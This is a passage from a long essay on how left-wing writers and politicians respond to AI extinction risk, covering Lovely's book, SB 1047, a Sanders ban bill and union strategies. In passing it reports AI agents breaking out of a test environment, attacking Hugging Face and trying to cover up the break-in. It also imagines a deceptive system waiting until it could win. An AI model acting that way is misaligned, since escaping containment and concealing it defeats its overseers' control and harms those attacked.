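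Some people who fear extinction have treated AI's current harms as less important. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, wrote in 2022 that some people working on long-term AI policy tend to "ignore, minimize, or just not consider" AI's immediate problems. Hinton didn't sign the letter that nearly 2,700 Google employees wrote in support of Gebru after the company forced her out. When CNN later asked him why, he said her concerns weren't "as existentially serious" as machines taking over. Even Lovely ranks the dangers. The description of *Obsolete* carried by Agenda Bookshop says the book takes other concerns seriously but asks readers to "keep our eye on the ball", meaning the attempt to make them obsolete.

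Scherer's bubble creates perhaps the sharpest conflict between the two concerns. If AI shares collapsed, a government worried about pensions and jobs might lend money to the AI companies or buy more of their services. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10 percent might prefer to let the companies fail, even though this wouldn't help the retired teacher who had lost $20,000, because the companies would then have less money to train more powerful models.

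## What do these writers want done?

Lovely and Phillips both want the law to stop AI companies from deciding for themselves how much danger everyone else should bear, and neither proposes waiting for socialism first. In 2024 Lovely was asking for liability rules and whistleblower protections, and by September 2026 he was calling for a shutdown. Phillips wants both unions and regulators to put pressure on the companies.

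### From liability rules to a shutdown

When Lovely spoke to Robinson in late 2024, he wanted the United States to pass binding rules at home, then reach an agreement with China, and only then try for a wider treaty. American companies had promised the government that they would test their models and share the results, but they faced no penalty for breaking that promise. Lovely wanted industry and government to agree on best practices, and any company that ignored them to be "on the hook" for the damage its model did. He also wanted legal protection for employees who speak out. Without it, a company that got an alarming result from one safety test could run different tests until one came out well, and an employee who told the public would be risking their career.

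California nearly enacted a law like this. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and let the state's attorney general sue a company that broke the rules and caused serious harm. Both houses passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that a law based on a model's size and cost would miss smaller models in risky uses and could give the public a false sense of security.

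Lovely blamed industry pressure when he wrote about the veto for Jacobin, but he gave Robinson another explanation. He thought Newsom might have signed the bill if he had believed an AI catastrophe had a decent chance of happening before he ran for president. Better evidence could have changed Newsom's mind if he vetoed the bill out of disbelief, but if he was responding to lobbying, the bill's supporters needed some power of their own. Lovely expected serious rules only after a smaller disaster had alarmed people, and he worried that they would then be a hasty fix.

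In *Help me launch Obsolete*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lovely says the only adequate way to avoid the dangers of machines that can fully replace human labour is to stop trying to build them. While writing *Obsolete*, he had at first looked for milder proposals that wouldn't get him written off as naive, such as building a "pause button". He now thinks that "in an effort to be taken seriously by Very Serious People" he hadn't been serious himself.

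Lovely wants more than better engineering because of what he calls the "Alignment Polycrisis". Engineers have to get machines to do what people want, and people have to want the right things. Even then, unregulated companies will do only as much alignment work as helps them compete, and fear of foreign adversaries pushes governments into their own race. He concludes that solving the alignment problem is neither necessary nor sufficient, because people could avoid the danger by not building the machine, and a perfectly obedient machine could still put them out of work.

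Lovely says the history of the Nuclear Freeze movement helped convince him that stopping is possible. In the early 1980s the movement asked the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Around a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. Ronald Reagan had opposed the campaign, but in 1984 he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and in 1987 he signed a treaty scrapping a whole class of missiles. Lovely credits the movement with Reagan's change of course. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, surely deserves some of the credit too, and the freeze itself never happened. The movement is still a useful precedent, because an unsympathetic president did end up negotiating. But that took five years, and AI, unlike missiles, could help design its successors in the meantime.

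The book also has a chapter called "Actually Democratic AI", presumably a dig at executives who describe the race with China as democracy against autocracy. Lovely complains that a tiny group is attempting something most people don't want. But if companies offered voters cures for cancer and a guaranteed income, a majority might tell the companies to carry on, and Lovely would have to decide whether he cares more about democracy or about stopping them. Americans are also only about 4 percent of the world's population, so even a democratic American decision to build superintelligence would impose the risk on the other 96 percent without asking them.

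Lovely published his call for a shutdown in the Guardian two days after Coxon resigned. In *Arrêter l'IA ?*, a French translation of the column, Lovely (2026) argues that humanity lost control of AI almost as soon as it became possible to lose it.

### Phillips and the Sanders bill

Phillips opens his essay with the bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar were planning, and he agrees with Sanders that the danger is real. He suggests that the treaties the bill calls for might resemble those on nuclear and biological weapons. On the same day, In These Times published Sanders's own case for a ban, *Bernie Sanders on Why Superintelligent AI Is an Existential Threat*.

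Sanders and Casar presented the bill on 23 September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that companies would have to submit their plans before starting development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. The requirement to submit plans would apply even to systems still in internal testing, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

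The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. This part needs careful drafting because, on a strict reading, the ban on deception would already apply to existing models, such as the OpenAI agents that tried to cover up their break-in. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI.

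The bill is unlikely to pass. It had no number when its sponsors presented it, and Cappelletti doubted it would pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. If it still hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to introduce it again.

Phillips asks how labour power and state regulation can form a "pincer movement" around AI's dangers. Robinson had similarly argued in 2024 that only the state, or perhaps a well-organised and militant union, can control what a corporation does. Unions have already won some limits on AI. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and their new contract stopped studios from forcing them to use AI. But the contract has no effect on what OpenAI builds.

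The workers who could interrupt AI development are mostly those who write the code and those who build and power the data centres. OpenAI's staff showed their strength in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, and they won within days. This was perhaps the most effective collective action by AI workers to date, but its aim was to restore their boss, and many of them owned shares that would have lost value if he had gone. Phillips's essay also warns against treating blue-collar workers as "class traitors". Electricians who wire data centres have good reason to resent activists who want the sites closed, but they are among the few people who could stop construction.

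### Could mass unemployment win a ban?

The most detailed argument for getting workers to stop AI is *Automation and its Discontents* (2025), by the Oslo researchers Sterri and Skjelbred, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. It responds to a proposal by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that campaigners should use AI accidents to win a lasting ban. Sterri and Skjelbred would rather campaigners used job losses, because they think accidents are unreliable. A small accident looks like a glitch that engineers can fix, a huge one may come too late, and a deceptive system might cause none until it was strong enough to win.

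1. AI replaces workers quickly and in many industries at once. Retraining takes time, and some people don't bother because they expect AI to take the next job too.
2. The speed gives workers a common grievance, even across borders. If the change were slow, governments could calm people with small concessions, and someone who lost a job might blame themselves for not learning new skills.
3. Unions turn the anger into a political demand. They have far more members than AI safety groups and more experience of organising internationally, and small businesses may join them.
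4. Governments agree to freeze AI at a level where it can't threaten more jobs. This also keeps companies from building anything powerful enough to cause extinction.

The plan's main attraction is that a union member could support all of it without believing that AI might cause human extinction. This approach resembles Lovely's decision to put work at the centre of *Obsolete*.

The strategy also has a nasty implication, because if workers rebel only when the shock is sudden, anything that softens it gets in the way. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that in the short run this might mean opposing labour protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income, because "workers need to feel the pain". They call the strategy ethically dubious, but think it less bad than letting accidents happen, since society normally allows firms to replace people with machines. They also admit that mass unemployment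 could bring authoritarians to power or leave more skilled people willing to commit atrocities. The plan would need some people to speed up automation while others organised the workers it harmed, so it would probably fail if it became public, and unions seem unlikely to agree to any of it.

The paper's historical example doesn't help its case much either. Sterri and Skjelbred cite the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811, as evidence that anger over lost work is a potent political force. But the Luddites failed to get rid of the machines. The government sent some 12,000 troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

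The plan's weak point is timing, because workers are most likely to demand a ban after AI has taken a lot of jobs, when they may have lost the power to strike for one. Suppose a country has 100 million workers. When AI has replaced 5 million of them, the other 95 million could still bring the economy to a halt, but most of them aren't angry yet. When it has replaced 60 million, many people are angry, but only 40 million can strike, and their employers are used to operating with fewer workers. The movement has to win between those two points, and the rapid automation the plan relies on shortens that period.

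Sterri and Skjelbred don't discuss this problem, but their paper contains a partial answer. They say that a reasonable expectation of automation could mobilise people, so workers might act while they still have jobs. Unemployed people can also vote. But a government wouldn't have to ban frontier research to win over workers who expect to lose their jobs. It could offer them a pension, or forbid companies to use AI in certain occupations while the research carried on. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that a ban on using AI would be weak, because investors could fund more powerful systems and wait for the ban to end.

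They consider the objection that dangerous systems will arrive before mass unemployment. They reply that AI companies need profitable products to keep investors interested, so widespread automation should come first. That reply is less reassuring after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment while most people still had their jobs.

The plan also fails if the job losses don't happen. In Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026), Nuno Teles argues that AI may create more jobs than it destroys in the short term, while employers use it to make work less skilled and hold down pay. The pressure on workers would then build gradually, which Sterri and Skjelbred themselves say tends to divide them.

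### How much of this is socialist?

Much of what these writers want isn't distinctively socialist. Liability rules and whistleblower protection are standard liberal reforms, and people on the right support tougher action too. According to Jacobin's review of *Obsolete*, Lovely notes in the book that Steve Bannon has found himself agreeing on AI with Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Public ownership, the traditional socialist remedy, would change the incentives differently from regulation or a ban.

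The invented firm from the argument about profit shows how. Its early launch earns $20 billion but costs society $100 billion on average.

| | Who gets the $20 billion? | Who decides whether to launch? | What is left of the race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | The firm, if its system passes | The firm, unless a regulator refuses | Firms hurry to pass the tests |
| Public ownership | The treasury | Officials | Other countries, and any firms still in private hands |
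| A ban | Nobody, if the ban works | Legislators, when they draw the line | Firms compete up to the line, or move abroad |

Regulation leaves the profit motive in place and is meant to make dangerous launches unprofitable. Since the firm couldn't pay for a disaster, it has to be penalized earlier, for launching without approval. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed $40 billion to cancel out the $20 billion gain. SB 1047 would have capped the fine for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, that is $100 million, or half a percent of the firm's gain, though a court could also have ordered the company to stop or to pay damages. The Sanders bill's prison terms would be harder to treat as a business expense, since an executive can't pass them on to shareholders.

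Public ownership deals with the externality most directly. If the public gets the $20 billion and also bears the $100 billion, its representatives should refuse to launch. But officials would make the decision, and they might care more about beating another country or pleasing a minister, as Soviet officials often did. Nationalising one company would also leave its competitors racing, so a government would need to take over all of them or regulate the rest.

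A ban removes the reward for building prohibited systems, but companies could still profit from those that fall just short of the legal definition. They would have an incentive to build such systems and to lobby for a looser definition. Lovely's case for stopping depends only on the claim that companies can't be trusted to stop by themselves, which many conservatives would accept. His argument becomes more socialist when he asks who should control the technology that remains legal.

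Teles wants the left to reject both Luddism and predictions of a jobs apocalypse, and to fight for public control of AI so that it can get rid of drudgery. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* doubts that public control would be enough. It criticises socialists' habit of proposing to regulate platforms, tax windfalls or nationalise leading firms, because these measures leave AI as capital designed it. A chatbot that talks like a companion and charges for access reflects commercial choices about what AI should be, so a nationalised OpenAI might run much the same product.

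The essay mainly criticises the economist Aaron Benanav, who wants elected investment boards to balance goals such as ecology, care and free time instead of maximising profit. It argues that people can't settle their values first and then apply them to AI, because using AI changes what they value. Nobody voted to make talking to bots part of daily life. The essay proposes many small, well-funded experiments instead. A city might run open models trained on local documents and let residents set the rules for using them in schools and clinics. Artists and archivists might build models for endangered languages.

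This programme starts from the kind of life people could have with AI and barely addresses extinction. A city's housing model would probably be legal under the Sanders bill, so the programme and the bill could coexist, but they differ over learning by trial and error. The essay calls for communities "to try, fail, and try again", which is a sensible way to find out whether a chatbot helps schoolchildren. People who fear extinction think a single failure could kill everyone, so they want proof of safety before anyone tries.

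### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Regulation often favours big firms because they can spread the cost over more sales. If approval for a model cost $10 million, OpenAI would hardly notice, but a start-up with $50 million would lose a fifth of its money. Large firms can also win over the regulator. In 1935 Congress extended the Interstate Commerce Commission's powers from railways to trucking, and for decades the commission used them to keep new trucking companies out.

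SB 1047 would have avoided part of this problem by exempting models that cost less than $100 million to train. It would also have started work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies. A start-up trying to overtake OpenAI would eventually have had to train a model above the $100 million threshold, but by then it could have afforded auditors.

The risk is greater under the Sanders bill, because companies would gain a lot from influence over a department that approves each advanced system. A complete ban on superintelligence gives nobody a monopoly on it, but the pause would keep OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the lead, because nobody would be allowed to build something better. Someone who fears extinction might accept that. A socialist would presumably want to tax the frozen companies' profits or cap their prices, as governments do with water and electricity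 suppliers.

### What if the government is hostile?

Public ownership gives control of a technology to whoever wins the next election. President Trump doesn't object to state ownership as such, since his government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have removed the limits itself.

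Regulation also depends on who is in charge. According to The Nation, Trump issued an order in December 2025 that gave his attorney general broad authority to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that kept them. In March his administration followed with a framework for overriding state laws. Futrelle's advice in the same magazine is to "regulate aggressively", but the states most willing to do so may end up fighting Washington in court. The president would choose the head of a Department of Artificial Intelligence, who could approve a friendly company's system and hold up its rival's. A ban would give a president less power to abuse, but only if it also covered military laboratories.

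### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

Lovely calls China the "trump card" that companies play against safety rules. He says they argue that America should race ahead now because a bigger lead would give it more time to spend on safety later. He doubts that America would ever use that time. Neither country can see exactly how advanced the other is, so the leader would never feel safe enough to slow down, especially when it was about to build what might be the most powerful weapon in history.

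Whether a pause could hold depends on what governments fear. A government that thinks superintelligence will let its owner dominate the world will race whatever its rival does, because the best outcome for it is to race alone and the worst is to let its rival race alone. A government that thinks nobody could control superintelligence has nothing to gain from winning, and will stop if it can be sure its rival has stopped too. Robinson pointed out that Washington and Moscow agreed on arms control during the Cold War. Lovely replied that by the end of the Cold War people widely believed a nuclear war had no winner, but that leaders don't yet believe this about AI. Trump clearly doesn't believe it. Roll Call reports that he said "whoever wins superintelligence wins" in the week Sanders presented his bill.

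Governments that wanted to stop would need inspectors. Under the 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket plant in Utah, and American inspectors lived beside one in Votkinsk, Russia. Large data centres are at least as hard to hide as missile factories, because they use as much electricity as a city. Better algorithms are easier to hide, and they reduce the number of chips needed to cheat.

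Fear of AI can also worsen the rivalry it is supposed to reduce. Jacobin raised this worry in a May 2023 report on longtermists and the American controls on chip exports to China, which began in October 2022. The controls may allow more time by slowing Chinese companies, but they also give the Chinese government reason to suspect that an American proposal to pause is another way to keep China behind. Lovely considers the controls part of the "clash of civilizations" thinking he wants to end.

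Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would tell the new department to seek an agreement, but the pause wouldn't wait for it. The pause could last a long time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and took another year and a half to issue its main mortgage rules. A pause that long could use up the whole American lead unless Chinese companies slowed down too, and a senator worried about China will want some assurance that they would before voting for the bill.

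## How has the rest of the left received them?

At first the left hardly responded. Lovely wrote in February 2024, a month after his cover story came out, that he had received no serious negative feedback from the left. Most of those who disagreed probably didn't think the subject was worth arguing about, though he may have won some readers over.

Effective altruists were more critical of Lovely. One liked the story but suspected that he had included the line about capitalism versus humanity to earn left-wing credentials. Another objected that the Soviet Union had built dangerous weapons without capitalists. Lovely replied that he had tried to describe the industry as it is now, without claiming much about what would happen under a different system. He added that David Chalmers had told him socialist societies would also face strong pressure to build AGI.

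Left-wing writers began arguing about it among themselves in 2026, first over an essay that accused them of ignoring AI and then over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

### Four magazines and a podcast host

In *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay for the newsletter Transformer, Dan Kagan-Kans quotes a sentence or so from each of four magazines. The Nation compared what an AI system knows to a calculator's knowledge that 2 plus 3 is 5. The New Republic wrote that chatbots cannot think or understand language, and The New York Review of Books called them plagiarists. N+1 wrote that large language models have "unrivaled pattern-processing power" but no intelligence. Kagan-Kans also quotes Will Menaker, a host of the left-wing podcast Chapo Trap House, who answered a discussion of advanced AI by asking what would happen if China got time travel or warp speed first.

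Kagan-Kans concludes that the left has convinced itself that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore all at once, and has ceded the debate to the right. He thinks left-wing politicians are doing better than left-wing intellectuals. He also rates conservative magazines above left-wing ones, citing a writer in Commentary who expects people to grow comfortable with the idea that AI models think. He foresees some practical disadvantages for the left as well. According to the American Association of Political Consultants, 44 percent of Republican consultants use AI for work every day, compared with 28 percent of Democratic ones.

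Kagan-Kans's four quotations show that four magazines printed these opinions, but not how often they did so or what else they printed. The Nation copublished Lovely's *Obsolete* and in 2026 ran an article called "Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers". Kagan-Kans doesn't mention Jacobin or Current Affairs, where socialists have argued about extinction the most. He also hand-picked his conservative quotations. None of the four magazine quotations is about extinction, and a writer who thinks chatbots understand nothing can still fear what somebody might do with them.

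He names one exception on the left, the British journalist Aaron Bastani, whose 2019 book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* imagines machines freeing people from work. But Bastani "does not appear to be on board with generative AI", according to Aftermath, a site that covers video games and the internet.

Brian Merchant answered Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. His evidence is that Americans have repeatedly told pollsters they are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions have often stopped data centres, and that the public cheered the actors and screenwriters who struck in 2023. He gives the left only part of the credit, since AI executives have frightened people without its help. He also wonders whether those who call the left ignorant really want to change what the debate is about.

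Merchant and Kagan-Kans can both be right, because Merchant counts victories over the industry while Kagan-Kans asks whether left-wing writers understand what the technology can do. A campaign can stop a data centre by talking about water and electricity bills even if nobody in it has a view on superintelligence.

Catherine Bracy leads TechEquity, a Californian group that heads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights and consumer organisations. Bracy's *The Critics are Right* mostly sides with Kagan-Kans, and says the belief that AI is a trick is widespread among people who work on AI policy on the left. But Bracy doesn't ask them to believe in AGI, and thinks that whether it is close "doesn't really matter", at least politically, because AI is already changing society. Bracy's complaint is more that the left talks about governance and corporate power when people are worried about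 their children and what it means to be human. Bracy found the most compelling argument for regulating AI in an interview with Steve Bannon.

Bracy, who runs a large left-wing coalition on AI, had recently been to a conference in New Orleans organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. The guests included religious leaders, right-leaning influencers and parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots. Bracy had never met 97 percent of them, yet they agreed on a joint declaration within two days. Bracy had met very few people campaigning on AI from other perspectives, which supports Kagan-Kans's picture of a left whose members talk mainly to each other.

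Freddie deBoer gave a different answer to another critic. He argued that a truly big change won't need people shouting at everyone to pay attention, according to *The left need sharper AI politics*, a May 2026 New York Times column. The columnist agrees, but points out that the change could come suddenly rather than gradually, in which case it would help to have thought about it beforehand. The columnist doesn't expect a developed left-wing politics of AI until the technology has reshaped the economy much more than it has so far.

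### Nathan Robinson, 2022 to 2026

Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, is the best-documented case of a left-wing critic whose view has shifted. When Lovely tweeted about "The Socialist Case for Longtermism" in 2022, Robinson dismissed the part about AI. A blog post attacking him, *Nathan Robinson’s Primary Argument Against AI Risk*, claims that his main objection was that AI risk sounded like science fiction, and that he liked to call superintelligence a "hypothetical computer monster". The blogger may not have presented Robinson's reasons fairly. The post also shows how distant the danger seemed at the time, since even the blogger expected machines to take about fifty years to surpass people at everything.

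By the time he interviewed Lovely in late 2024, Robinson had been trying out image and music generators and was "totally fascinated" by how fast they improved. He brought up science fiction again, but this time not as an objection. He said killer robots sounded silly and like science fiction, but he was very alarmed by the humanoid robot Elon Musk had been demonstrating. He expected that someone would give it a weapon and that it would exterminate a village without moral qualms if told to.

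That fear is about machines that obey. Robinson still didn't see why a machine would kill everyone of its own accord, and in September 2026 he asked on X how it would do so. That month his magazine, Current Affairs, published the article arguing that a product shouldn't exist if its makers think it could wipe out humanity. The article concedes that AI "clearly risks causing many kinds of catastrophic harms", but leaves the question of extinction open with the words "whether or not". It mainly criticizes the "ruthless private companies" that have so much power over the future.

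Between 2022 and 2026, Robinson went from mocking the danger to accepting that AI could do enormous damage, while remaining unconvinced about extinction. The article's title puts the burden on the companies to stop either saying such things or building such products, so he can use it without being convinced himself. This works well as an accusation but is less useful as a reason for a ban, because a company's belief in a danger doesn't prove that the danger exists. A critic who thinks the engineers are deluded needs another reason to stop them, such as the lesser catastrophes.

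### Seventeen days in Jacobin

Jacobin published four essays on the subject between 8 and 24 September 2026. The first, published on the day Coxon resigned, was about Lovely's *Obsolete*. Richard Seymour attacked the extinction warning on the 16th, and Leigh Phillips defended taking it seriously on the 17th. Branko Marcetic's essay, a week later, was about the harm AI is already doing.

The short summaries under the headlines contradict each other. On the Wednesday, Jacobin told readers that "this extinction fantasy distracts from the real damage" of AI. On the Thursday, it wrote under Phillips's headline that AI poses dangers "that we can't afford to ignore". Seymour's essay has a still of Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2*, while Phillips's has a picture of Bernie Sanders speaking at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington two days earlier. The editors put all four essays in the science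 and technology section, and also filed Phillips's under "Unions" and the one about *Obsolete* under "Work".

Jacobin probably had no firm position on AI extinction risk, since it printed those two summaries a day apart. Its editors were evidently willing to let contributors disagree, as they had been since 2022, when they ran Lovely's piece on longtermism. In December 2025 they had also run an essay telling readers to believe neither the hype nor the doom. But publishing an essay isn't endorsing it, and editors like debates because people read them. So we can't infer from these pieces what Jacobin's staff think, let alone its subscribers.

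None of the four essays argues that extinction is likely, and all four favor giving AI companies less power. Marcetic's unintentionally comes closest to a position both sides could accept. In its caption, Jacobin blames exaggerated claims about AI's abilities for the technology's use in war and medicine, where people who don't know the technology tend to believe it even when it is wrong. Anyone who worries about AI agents getting access to weapons could agree with that.

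### Blaming the owners

Several other writers on the left accepted that AI was dangerous, then quickly turned to the people who own it. One was Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who is now one of the movement's fiercest critics. Four days before Coxon resigned, Torres (2026) condemned companies for releasing "extremely dangerous technologies" without the public's consent in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an article for the left-wing site Truthdig. Torres rejects longtermism entirely but objects to the race on much the same grounds as Lovely, who has also complained about the lack of public consent.

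Matt Stoller writes about monopolies and is not a socialist. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) says the "more immediate danger" is that the people building AI will decide how the law treats them. The investigative site The Lever and ScheerPost, another left-wing outlet, both ran the essay.

In *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, the British journalist Jonathan Cook (2026) concedes a large part of the extinction argument, despite his headline. He thinks it wise to assume that a superintelligence would care about people no more than people care about ants or spiders, a comparison close to Stephen Hawking's anthill analogy. But he replies that billionaires are already destroying the planet and that AI is a new tool for finishing the job.

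Alberto Garzón, who led Spain's United Left and served as minister for consumer affairs, finds the idea of AI killing everyone outlandish. Drawing on *Frankenstein*, Garzón (2026) argues in *Have we lost control over AI?* that the monster is a convenient story that takes attention away from the doctor who made it. He does consider other AI risks serious, including one that American writers tend to overlook. He thinks a country that lets an American company's AI run its electricity grid gives the United States a weapon to use against it.

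### Further left

Radicals don't divide neatly on this question. In March 2026 the Communist Party of Australia (Marxist-Leninist) published a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on earth. Two party members wrote the review, and they differ in tone. Alex M and Duncan B (2026) write in *Book Review* that readers may laugh at the prediction. Duncan B says it seems less far-fetched when one considers people like Musk, who can't be trusted to care about the consequences as long as they get there first.

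Seymour also distrusts the people in charge, and he takes that as a reason to disbelieve them. Duncan B and Lovely take the danger more seriously because of their distrust. Their inference is at least as natural for a socialist, since socialists don't usually conclude from a mine owner's bad character that the mine is safe.

Alex M thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's book is badly argued and, after searching online for someone who could explain why, found a review by Will MacAskill. MacAskill is a philosopher who cofounded effective altruism and wrote a well-known book defending longtermism, though the Marxist-Leninists don't mention either fact. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares confuse an AI that sometimes fails to do what its makers intended with one that tries hard to disempower humanity. He also expects progress to be fast but doubts it would come in one enormous overnight leap.

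MacAskill's third objection concerns evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to natural selection, which shaped people to spread their genes but produced people who use contraception. They argue that engineers may likewise fail to control what an AI wants. MacAskill replies that AI developers will be trying to build systems that keep to their intended goal in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas evolution had no such aim. Alex M and Duncan B misread this as a remark about companies' determination to build superintelligence. If MacAskill is right, engineers have an advantage that evolution lacked, though they still have to make use of it.

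The review ends by adding "the possibility of the end of humanity" to a list of AI's harms that already includes job losses, deepfake pornography, surveillance and the killing of civilians. Duncan B doesn't believe that the great powers will ever agree to ban superintelligence, because no country wants to be left behind. The review's solution is socialist revolution, but a revolution in all the relevant countries may not come any sooner than an international treaty.

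Other revolutionaries treat existential danger as part of the hype. In October 2026 ZNetwork reposted *In The Crosshairs Of AI* (Smith, 2026), the first part of a long interview series from the socialist magazine Tempest. Smith talks to two tech workers, Josh and Yasmine, and promises to discuss "both the financial and existential 'hype' around AI". The introduction attributes the frenzy to a "mad rush for profit and power" and to the hope that AI will rescue global capitalism from its slump. Later parts cover labour, imperialism and how the left can organise.

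Three days after that, the Marxist magazine Cosmonaut published almost the opposite view. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Nicolas Villarreal (2026) argues that current technology is on course for AGI "with all the associated risks", and that left-wing scepticism about AI has "warped many otherwise hardnosed perspectives". He had written about the politics of AI for the magazine in 2023 and was checking how his predictions had held up. He accepts that there is an AI bubble and that nobody should take the labs at their word. He expects AGI to bring a new phase of class struggle and a new economic logic, which puts him closer to Lovely's book than to the cover story on extinction.

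### Why so much resistance?

Kagan-Kans asked Matt Bruenig, founder of the left-wing People's Policy Project, to explain the scepticism. Bruenig told Transformer that the technology industry had a "credibility problem" because it had spent the decade before chatbots on blockchains and cryptocurrencies that seemed completely useless. Diehl, in *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, likewise attributes left-wing hostility to distrust that the industry has earned. A writer at Aftermath described turning sharply left partly out of disappointment with techno-optimism, which suggests that distrust of the industry also leads some people to the left.

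This explains a good deal, but conservatives lived through the crypto boom too. If their magazines really are less sceptical about AI, the difference must have another cause as well. Phillips also remembers crypto with contempt, yet reached the opposite conclusion from Seymour.

Left-wing readers may also be hearing from an unrepresentative group of experts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, told Kagan-Kans that researchers who expect rapid progress have disproportionately gone into industry, partly because they need so much computing power. Peer review is slow, so academic papers tend to describe models a generation or two old. Readers who trust universities and distrust companies will therefore hear mostly from sceptics like Emily Bender, whose "stochastic parrots" paper has about 8,000 citations.

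Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, however, have far more citations than Bender, and Bengio is still a professor. Most signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were academics. Left-wing writers who cite Bender are therefore choosing some academics over others, which deference to universities can't explain. A historian who commented on Kagan-Kans's essay suggested that Kagan-Kans was looking at the wrong academics. The historian wrote that people in the humanities are mainly upset that chatbots have destroyed the college essay, and that they cope by insisting ChatGPT gets everything wrong.

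Dislike of effective altruism probably matters more. In November 2022, two months after Lovely made the socialist case for longtermism, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Leftists who already saw the movement as a hobby for billionaires could now connect it to a notorious crypto scandal. The suspicion has lasted. Merchant introduces Transformer to his readers as an effective altruist newsletter, and Ó hÉigeartaigh says people regularly call him a useful idiot for Big Tech. Some of the hostility is mutual, as Bracy complains that AI safety groups save their harshest criticism for the left.

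Lovely raised the same danger with Robinson twice. In 2022 he presented it alongside longtermism, and Robinson made fun of it. Two years later Lovely talked about profit, competition and broken promises at OpenAI, and Robinson listened sympathetically. This suggests that the framing made a difference. But ChatGPT had also come out in between, and Robinson had spent hours playing with image generators, so the technology itself may have changed his mind.

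Writers also face hostility for taking AI seriously. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes calmly about AI, said he would post less about it on Bluesky because the subject was so fraught there. A fairly well-known left-wing journalist replied, "Maybe we can chase him off the goddamn earth too." A freelancer who depends on left-wing editors and readers might well decide to write about something else.

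All of these are reasons why somebody might disbelieve the extinction warning, and none of them bears on whether it is true.

### Do left-wing voters agree with left-wing writers?

Lovely suspected in 2024 that ordinary democratic socialists would be more open to the warning than the people who write for them. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who was running for Congress on a programme of AI regulation, had a similar impression. He told Transformer that the people who approach him are worried about what AI can do and don't dismiss it. They may not be typical, since people who think AI is a fad have little reason to raise it with a politician.

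In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Democratic politicians have been slower to respond. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) describes likely presidential candidates avoiding the subject, though candidates of both parties in the 2026 midterms were quicker to support a pause on data centres. The progressive pollster Adam Carlson told Axios that Democrats were being "overly cautious" and risked letting a Republican like JD Vance take up the issue first.

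But a voter can be concerned about AI, or want to stop a data centre, because of electricity bills, cheating at school or fear of losing a job. Most Democrats aren't socialists either. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, participants thought AI's immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading headlines about extinction. On that evidence, the public ranks the dangers in much the same order as most left-wing writers. Voters may differ in assuming that the technology works, which readers of N+1 or *The AI Con* have been told to doubt.
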